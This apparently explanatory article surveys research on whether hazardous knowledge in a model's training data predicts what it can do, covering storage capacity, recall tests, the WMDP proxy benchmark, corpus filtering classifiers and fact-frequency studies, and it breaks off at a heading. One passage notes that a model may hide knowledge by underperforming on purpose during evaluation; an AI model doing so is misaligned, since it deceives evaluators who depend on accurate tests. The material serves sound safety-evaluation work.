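# Does hazardous knowledge in training data predict what a language model can do with it?

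## What separates having read something from being able to do it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on enormous collections of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, some of which describe dangerous biology, chemistry or computer attacks. In this field, hazardous knowledge means information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, though much of it also has legitimate uses in medicine, research and defence. Developers and governments want to know how much of this knowledge a given model can use, and one obvious place to look is its training data. How well the training data predicts this depends on what happens between training on a document and producing an answer.

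### From documents to parameters

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs through the whole collection of training text, called the corpus, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the procedure. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely. This method is gradient descent, and in the models of that period it ran for between 100,000 and a million steps, each covering a large batch of text.

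Training on a paper about a drug slightly changes a very large set of numbers, and every other document in the corpus changes the same numbers. The model doesn't store the papers as files, and it wouldn't have room for them anyway. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. To measure how much a model can hold, they trained small models on random strings of bits. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of 2 bits and uses a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, 8 billion parameters hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly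 one five-hundredth of a bit for each training token. The models that Morris and colleagues trained had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to larger ones is an extrapolation, but a modest error would still leave the model's capacity far smaller than its training data.

Morris and colleagues divide what a model stores in its limited capacity into memorisation, which is information about the particular texts in the corpus, and generalisation, which is information about the patterns that produce such texts. Generalisation lets a model, for example, add two numbers correctly even if that sum never appeared in its training data. When trained on real text, their models memorised particular texts until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace that information with reusable patterns.

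Fine-tuning and text supplied at run time can both change a model's performance after pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which alters the model's parameters again. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, though it can also add subject matter. Text supplied at run time goes in the prompt, the input to which the model responds, and leaves the parameters unchanged. Chang and Bergen report that a few worked examples in the prompt can be enough for a model to perform a new task. A user can also paste in a paper, or a search tool can fetch one. Evaluators call a test open-book if the model receives a text that contains the answer, and closed-book otherwise.

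### Five steps from a document to an effect

To take a benign example, ibuprofen and similar painkillers (NSAIDs) can slow the body's removal of methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and some other conditions. The methotrexate can then build up to a harmful level. For a medical paper describing this interaction to affect a patient through a language model, the training corpus has to contain the information (presence) and the model's parameters have to store it (encoding). The model then has to produce it when asked (recall) and use it correctly in a new problem or a longer task (application). Finally, somebody has to act differently as a result (effect in the world).

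A paper may be missing from the training data because it sits behind a paywall or came out after the developer collected the corpus. A 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, summarises evidence that language models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training data ended. Knowledge can also be only partly present. One document might explain how the kidneys clear methotrexate and another how NSAIDs affect the kidneys, while no document connects the two.

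Encoding depends on the model as well as the text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training data. Each model was given the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had to either continue the sentence or answer a question immediately. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses on at least one task were correct. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded between 95% and 98%. Models could easily do worse on a detail from a single specialist paper on methotrexate than on these encyclopaedia facts.

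Calderon and colleagues tested recall by asking plain questions without the passage. A model had to pass four questions, two in each direction, again with more than half of its gradable answers correct. In the drug example, one direction would ask "which painkillers are risky with methotrexate?" and the other would give the painkillers and ask for the drug. When they had to answer immediately, the strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. Letting them generate intermediate reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but missed. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needs only one success to count as having encoded a fact but must pass all four questions to count as recalling it. The distinction still matters for risk assessment, because a single failed question is weak evidence that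 a model lacks a fact.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave the records of 277 patients in north-west England to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, without access to reference works. The model flagged a problem in all 206 patients who had one, but it identified all the issues and the right response to them for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Of the 178 catalogued failures, 25 were factual errors and the other 153 (86%) came from misjudging the context. For one patient taking methotrexate with an NSAID, the model recalled the interaction but gave poor advice. It recommended withholding the methotrexate without allowing for the relapse of a serious illness that this could cause, and it didn't suggest asking a specialist. A single clinician graded the output with the model's answers in view,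 which Normand and colleagues think inflated the agreement, so the true rate of correct outputs may be lower than 46.9%.

Good advice also has to reach a person who can use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios either with a language model or with another source of help. Although models of this kind get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams, people did better with online searches or their own judgement. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes misled them. A patient who asks about a sore knee without mentioning that they take methotrexate may well be recommended ibuprofen, even though the two drugs can interact dangerously. The models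 in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do. It does show that high exam marks don't guarantee that a model will be useful to people. Uplift trials measure usefulness directly by comparing how well people do a task with a model to how well they do it with the resources they would otherwise have.

### Two ways to be wrong

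Anyone who infers a model's abilities from its corpus can make two opposite errors.

A model's training data can contain knowledge that the model can't use. For example, the corpus might include the methotrexate paper, but the model could be too small to have stored the interaction, unable to produce it when asked, or bad at applying it to a real patient's record. Searching the corpus wouldn't reveal any of these failures.

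A model can also have the ability without having the knowledge beforehand. With enough general pharmacology, it might work out the interaction from the two separate facts about kidneys. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let the strongest models answer questions about 5–20% of the facts that they had not encoded and could not answer directly, although the encoding test may have missed some facts that were encoded. Someone can also supply the missing text later, in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology (biology with both harmful and beneficial uses) from a corpus before pretraining. The resulting models did poorly on closed-book questions about that subject but much better when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

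Assuming that a model can use any hazardous knowledge in its training data could lead a developer to remove useful science from the data for little gain in safety, or a regulator to restrict a model that can do nothing dangerous. The opposite error, assuming that a model lacks an ability because the relevant knowledge wasn't in its training data, gives false reassurance and is probably the worse mistake when the concern is catastrophic misuse.

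### Examining the data or testing the model

A data-level evaluation, or data audit, assesses risk by examining the training data rather than the trained model. A behavioural test gives the model questions or tasks and scores what it does.

One of the two main reasons people want data audits is that an audit can take place before anyone has paid for the training run, when removing a document is still cheap. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and, as O'Brien and colleagues stress, nobody can withdraw the copies that already exist.

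The other reason is that an audit does not depend on how the model behaves. A model may have hazardous knowledge but not show it because it was trained to refuse dangerous requests, because the prompt was badly chosen, or because it is underperforming on purpose. Evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance, but they can never be sure they have found it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their own attempts to draw hazardous knowledge out of their models give only a lower bound on the worst case. A search of the corpus avoids this problem, but it directly shows only whether the knowledge is present in the training data, whereas a behavioural test can in principle show whether the model can recall and apply the knowledge and, with human participants, what effect it has in the world.

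### Proxies and the WMDP benchmark

Both kinds of evaluation are hard to publish, because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. Published work therefore relies on proxies, which are safer bodies of knowledge or tests that stand in for the hazardous ones. EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering experiments, explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that it could be fairly open about its data and results because the proxy knowledge is not unsafe in itself. It still did not release the text it had filtered out.

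The usual proxy test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with 3,668 questions, though another version of the paper lists 4,157. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more reviewed each one in biology and chemistry. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive and took legal advice on US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

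Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that picks at random scores 25% on average. If a model has the knowledge for a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. This correction assumes that a model without the knowledge is equally likely to pick any option, but the form of some questions gives the answer away. Li and colleagues reported 81.6% on the biology questions for GPT-4 and 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, a small open model.

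During the review the team set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, and their scores on both sets fell together after unlearning, a procedure that alters a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge of the same kind. But the private questions came from the same writing process and tested the same sort of knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model can apply that knowledge.

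Li and colleagues write that models with high scores on their multiple-choice test are "not necessarily unsafe", since they may be unable to combine what they know into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Multiple-choice questions cannot distinguish memorisation from understanding, and many of the biology questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. The test also does not show whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful and timely way. It does not strictly measure recall either, because the right answer is among the options. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick out an answer from a list when they could not produce it unaided.

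A low score is more informative. Li and colleagues take it to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable for a model without access to outside sources, provided the evaluators have tried hard to elicit its best performance, but it is much weaker for a model with a search tool.

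## How can one tell whether a training corpus contains hazardous knowledge?

Training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. O'Brien and colleagues trained only small research models, and their main corpus still held about 410 million web documents. Auditors therefore use software to pick out the documents that deserve attention. The methods range from word lists, which take almost no compute, to large language models that read every document.

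### Searching for words and phrases

A keyword filter flags every document that contains enough terms from a list. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers on the kind of biology that WMDP covers. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms, and flagged any document containing at least two of them.

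In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were of that kind. It did worse on ordinary web pages, where Llama put only about 11% of a sample of about 75,000 flagged pages in the target category. If that sample is typical, most of the 34.5 million documents that the list removed from the main corpus were harmless. The 98% is probably too high, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. The team also labelled only web pages that the list had already flagged, so it could not count the pages the list missed. A keyword list will miss any text that describes a hazardous idea in everyday words.

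Phrase search counts how often an exact string of words occurs in a corpus and returns the documents that contain it. To make this fast, the software first indexes the corpus. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, indexed ten public corpora using an ordinary search engine that also accepts combinations of phrases. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that a computer can look up a phrase of any length much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The index covers four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. A compressed version by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, covers 46 terabytes of text and takes up less than half as much space as the text. Building it took the equivalent of 50 days on one large server. Anyone can query it through a web page,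 and counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

Auditors often want to know whether two phrases, such as the names of a substance and a technique, occur in the same document. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found that infini-gram's approximate counts sometimes missed rare pairs, so they used Elazar and colleagues' tool for those. Rare pairs are likely to matter most in a search for hazardous knowledge.

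OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's response and finding training documents that share long, distinctive passages with it, word for word. A search takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, one of which learned from 3.2 billion documents. They warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the response. A failed search is also weak evidence that the corpus lacks the information, because small changes of wording defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in computer code. In passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace then found only short fragments that many documents share, and it no longer ranked the true source first.

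### Classifying whole documents

A trained classifier learns from examples that people or models have labelled as hazardous or harmless. It then scores each new document, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a document is flagged. The classifiers that need the least compute look only at which words and pairs of words occur. Others are small language models that use context, so they can distinguish a computer virus from a biological one.

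O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model as a classifier on about 198,000 documents and used it on part of their data to check what the keyword list had flagged. Filtering, including this check, took less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. They set the classifier's threshold low so that it would miss few hazardous documents, so it also removed some harmless ones. A random sample of the removed documents includes an article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Their labelled examples were mostly scientific papers, and they acknowledge that the classifier may do worse on lectures, news stories or exam questions.

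A large language model can classify documents using a written policy on what counts as hazardous, without labelled examples. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and found it too expensive to run over a whole corpus (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Large models are therefore more useful for labelling a sample to train a cheaper classifier. Classification based on a policy will miss hazards that the policy describes badly or leaves out.

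Chen and colleagues also tried scoring each document by the difference in loss between a general model and a second model that had seen extra hazardous text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. If the second model predicts the document much better, the document probably resembles the hazardous text. The method could miss unfamiliar kinds of hazardous material, and it requires somebody to build and guard a model that specialises in dangerous subjects. Chen and colleagues based this method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well, so it was also too expensive to run on a full corpus.

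### Why accurate classifiers flag mostly harmless text

Hazardous documents are rare, which limits what even a good classifier can do. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million documents in a corpus are hazardous. A classifier flags 95% of the hazardous documents (its detection rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Specialists call the detection rate "recall", which is unrelated to a model's recall of facts. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and the F1 score combines precision and the detection rate in a single number between 0 and 1. The table compares the classifier's results on this corpus with those on a test set that contains equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents.

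| | Balanced test set | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless documents | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 100 | 999,900 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Both columns describe the same classifier. A developer who only wants to filter the corpus may accept the result, since discarding a million harmless documents removes only 1% of the text. An auditor who wants to know what the corpus contains has to sort through about a million flagged documents to find 9,500 hazardous ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the flagged documents to be hazardous.

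One remedy is to have a second classifier check the documents that the first one flags. If the two had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, about 9,000 hazardous and 10,000 harmless documents would remain flagged. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult documents, so the gain is likely to be smaller. The second classifier can also wrongly clear hazardous documents, and it cannot recover any that the first one missed.

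### How a better classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter of this kind to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated a test set. For the harmless half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. For the hazardous half, a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, had the highest F1 score on this test set, 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

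They then trained new models on filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone modestly lowered the trained model's score on WMDP. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best classifier in the test, as a second step, the trained model scored slightly higher than one trained on unfiltered data. That difference may be noise, but the second step clearly made the filter worse.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a short written policy may not capture what makes a text harmful as well as labelled examples do. Both explanations are plausible. The test may also have favoured the winner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it had written the documents it classified. Tidy answers to exam questions are also much easier to classify than forum threads, scanned reports and half-relevant papers.

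An F1 score on synthetic documents is therefore poor evidence that an audit works. Auditors need to test their classifier on documents from the corpus itself, including some that it did not flag. Chen and colleagues read a sample of flagged documents and judged the flags correct, but this checks only precision, not how many hazardous documents the classifier missed. Missed documents are very hard to find by sampling. In the example above, 500 hazardous documents remain among 99 million unflagged ones, so a reader would have to read about 200,000 of them to expect to find one.

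The team discovered that the two-step filter had failed only by training models on the filtered data, and an audit is supposed to avoid that expense. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer filtering at scale may learn that the filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

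### What counts as present?

Better classifiers would not settle every case, because it is often unclear what it means for a corpus to contain a piece of knowledge.

Searching a corpus for exact text can miss content that appears in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for rewordings of programming problems from two benchmarks in the open training data of Olmo 3. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieved the training texts closest to each problem, and had a language model judge whether the two matched. They found at least one match for 76% of the problems in one benchmark and for every problem in the other. Developers' standard methods for removing test questions from training data mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single method removed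 more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. The definition of a match was broad, since it included more general problems with the same solution, but this doesn't fully explain why the standard methods missed so many. Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computation. Converting 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end graphics processors, and that text included only 1% of the pretraining data along with the much smaller fine-tuning sets.

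*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a less compute-intensive compromise, a phrase search that tolerates changed, added and missing words. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions as present. The tolerant search flagged 36 more, and the team read these and found that 29 were genuine matches. The search still compares texts word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

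Translation causes a stronger form of the same difficulty, since an English keyword list will miss most Russian papers on the same subject. Casper and colleagues list the many languages of the web among the main obstacles to filtering at scale. Language models also make detection harder, because they can easily restate a paper with little of its original wording, and Elazar and colleagues found a great deal of synthetic text in public corpora. O'Brien and colleagues used a small model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to give their classifier more variety. A developer could therefore remove a hazardous paper and leave a model-written summary of it in the corpus.

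Knowledge can also sit in fragments of documents that are about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall the case of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its training documents were in English, but some contained a stray French phrase, such as a quoted saying, and with suitable prompts GPT-2 showed a basic ability in French. A search for French documents would have found almost nothing. A language is unusually easy to learn from fragments because its regular patterns turn up in every phrase, whereas a specialised laboratory fact may appear only once. Still, the example shows that a classifier that labels whole documents is too coarse, because it has to either discard an otherwise harmless document or keep the fragment.

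Rathi and Radford classify individual tokens. Using medicine as a proxy for a dangerous subject, they trained a classifier to mark the medical passages within a document. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, while their document-level classifier reached 0.94. The scores come from different tasks, so the lower one doesn't show that token filtering is worse. But when Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

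Documents that are harmless individually can also be hazardous together, if a model can combine what they contain. A classifier that examines each document separately cannot detect this. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to abilities. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text related to a subject, whereas the goal is to find text that makes a model better at it. Some of that text may not mention the subject at all. An auditor can therefore rule out only the forms of hazardous knowledge that the search was able to recognise.

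### What outsiders can see

Independent researchers can run these searches only on corpora they can obtain. Elazar and colleagues list several models with public training data, including Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, trained on a corpus called the Pile, and Google's T5, trained on one called C4. For the OLMo models, the Allen Institute publishes the data for every stage of training. For GPT-2 and Meta's first LLaMA models, outsiders have only public reconstructions of the original corpora, so a search can indicate what the training data contained but cannot confirm it.

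The developers of most widely used models disclose less than this about their training data. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Even open-weight models often come without their data. For instance, Spiesberger and colleagues had to treat Alibaba's Qwen3 as a model with closed data. The best substitute is to search public copies of the web, such as the three months of web crawls from early 2025 that Xu and colleagues indexed. Finding a document there makes it more likely that a developer's corpus included it, but developers filter web data and add licensed or private material.

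Developers decide what to disclose about filtering beyond what the law requires. Rathi and Radford report that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety, but published descriptions tend to be short. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used classifiers to remove several kinds of harmful material, including CBRN information, but considered measures taken after pretraining more effective because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

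For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters and roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and saw no substantial difference in biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because the two models may differ in other respects and halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it. Outsiders can't easily work out why O'Brien and colleagues got a better result. Casper and colleagues note that developers' published model descriptions often omit how much data they filtered out and how much computation they used to filter it.

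## Does the frequency of a fact in the data predict whether a model can recall it?

Models recall a larger share of the facts that appear more often in their training data. The case for predicting recall from the data alone is strongest for simple facts, such as where a poet was born, because researchers can count them fairly well and test them with short questions. But frequency predicts recall much less well for a single fact than for a large group of facts, and the number of repetitions a model needs depends partly on its size. An auditor who finds a fact in 12 documents therefore can't be sure from that count alone whether a model trained on them can recall it.

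### Counting facts and scoring recall

Most studies reduce a fact to a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Software cannot easily detect whether a passage states the fact, so the studies count the documents or sentences that mention both Dante and Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) checked 300 documents they had matched to trivia questions in this way. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a count of 12 means about four documents that state the fact. Counting the documents that mention either name alone works even worse, as that count did not correlate with accuracy for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

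Researchers also score recall in different ways. Kandpal and colleagues showed the model four worked examples, asked the question and accepted only an exact match with a listed answer. Others accept any response that contains the answer. Others use an easier, multiple-choice test that checks whether the model gives the true statement a higher probability than several false ones. Readers can compare the trends across these studies, but not the percentages.

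### Removing the documents and retraining

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in the public corpora used to train several families of models. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by an average of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, and the other models showed the same upward trend.

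Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. The team checked this against human answers to one of the question sets, and people did best on the questions about the rarest facts. But they had the background text in front of them, so this shows only that those questions were easy to answer from a text.

A retraining experiment gave better evidence about cause. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models hardly differed on questions with few relevant documents, because the original had seldom answered those correctly either.

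This is good evidence that models recall common facts because of the documents that mention them. It is less useful for estimating the effect of a filter. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which may explain part of the drop. The team also deleted all the relevant documents at once, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a filter caught only half of them.

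Their counts could help outsiders who study models with secret training data. Ranking the questions by frequency gave nearly the same order in four large corpora collected by different groups, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 (1 means an identical order). A public corpus can therefore give a fair idea of which everyday facts appear often in a closed model's training data. It is a less reliable guide for specialist facts, which may come from licensed collections.

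### Following recall through training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested copies of the open model OLMo-7B saved at many points in its training. They used 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages, and measured a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mentioned both names in the fact. After 41 billion tokens, frequency and recall were only weakly related. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens, and was 0.93 in the last copy tested, after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose after that.

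The correlation of 0.93 relates frequency to an average rate of success, which hides the differences between facts of similar frequency. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the recall of individual facts. For each language, they chose the frequency cut-off that worked best and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it. These predictions were right for between 60% and 84% of the facts, depending on the language. For English, the cut-off was 108 documents and the predictions were right 82% of the time. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been right almost as often.

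In English, all but seven of the roughly 215 mistakes were facts above the cut-off that the model failed to recall. In Arabic, where the best cut-off was 3,485 documents, almost all the mistakes were facts that the model recalled despite a count below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues argue that the model had learned most of these in English and could also produce them in Arabic. They found this mainly for facts about named things and for relations with few possible answers, such as continents, where lucky guesses may also have helped. An auditor who counts a fact in only one language could wrongly conclude that the model is unlikely to know it.

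### How many exposures different models need

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of four designs, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. They counted the sentences that mentioned both names and fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of sentences and α measures how quickly a model learns from repetition. The value of α ranged from 0.084 for a small GPT-2-style model to 0.120 for a medium-sized Llama-style model. The table gives the formula's probabilities for these two models.

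| Sentences with both names | GPT-2 design, 209 million parameters | Llama design, 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

Each tenfold increase in a fact's frequency adds roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. The curve underestimates accuracy on very common facts. The eight models scored between 79% and 89% on facts that occurred at least 1,024 times and between 26% and 33% on rarer ones. The larger model of each design did better on the less frequent facts, but not consistently on the common ones. Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the pattern continues above a billion parameters.

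*Neurograf v1* (2026) suggests that size still matters in somewhat larger models. On a trivia benchmark, its model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.6% and its model with 6 billion scored 65.0%. Across its five models, scores rose by about 19.6 points with each tenfold increase in size. All five trained on the same 131 billion tokens and so saw each fact equally often, which means no count taken from the corpus could have predicted the differences in their scores.

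In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear formula could turn, for instance, a model's internal representation of any country into its representation of that country's largest city. Such a formula worked reliably once the paired names had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to establish how this threshold depends on model size.

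Models can also recall facts that appear less often than these thresholds. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few worked examples, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. An auditor who took 1,000 exposures as the minimum for recall would have missed nearly all of this knowledge.

The same team tried to use a model's internal representations to estimate how often names appeared in its training data. Their estimates for single names were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their estimates of how often two names appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. The method therefore cannot yet replace searching the training data when a developer publishes a model's parameters but not the data.

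Researchers can count exactly how often a model sees an invented fact in training, because nobody else has written about it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes inserting such facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Studies of natural text report much slower learning, perhaps because many of the passages they count mention both names in a fact without stating the fact itself.

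In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks, such as comparing symbols that had a hidden order, into the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In a small model, training on ordinary text undid most of what one rare example had changed before the next example arrived, which may explain why larger models need fewer exposures. When the same number of examples came in batches further apart, the model learned the task less well. If facts behave like these tasks, two corpora that contain a fact equally often could produce different recall, depending on how its occurrences are spaced.

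### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies to measure how much knowledge they could store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Each biography contained about 47 bits, not counting the name. About 16 of those bits came from the birth date, which had 67,200 possible values, and the rest came from the birthplace, university, subject and employer. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, or about 300 million such biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this capacity exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

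Later work has produced similar results. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that a model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size, and that the number of facts it memorizes levels off after about 1,000 passes through the data. Morris and colleagues later estimated capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, less than twice Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

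Limited storage capacity alone would not keep a model from learning specialist knowledge. Suppose that 100,000 specialist papers contain 100 facts each and that each fact takes 50 bits to store. All the facts would then take 500 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 times that much.

How many of these facts a model can store also depends on the rest of the corpus. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. The model in the example would then have room for only 350 million bits, less than the papers need. Adding a short label to the start of every useful document, comparable to the name of its website, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. How a developer formats the documents can therefore greatly affect how much the model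 stores, and a count of names doesn't measure formatting.

Competition from other data can even cancel the effect of repetition. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them after about 3,000 exposures to each. Recall began to climb once their share passed about 30%. Gu and colleagues explain that training favours whatever reduces prediction errors most for the capacity it uses, so a small model learns the common patterns of web text instead of the biographies until the biographies are frequent enough that memorising them reduces errors more.

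The thresholds in this experiment are so high because the models were tiny and had hundreds of thousands of biographies to learn. The necessary share falls as a power law as models grow. So if a developer tests a corpus by training a small model on it, and that model doesn't learn a fact, the developer has little reason to expect that a large model won't learn it either.

### Rare facts in the largest models

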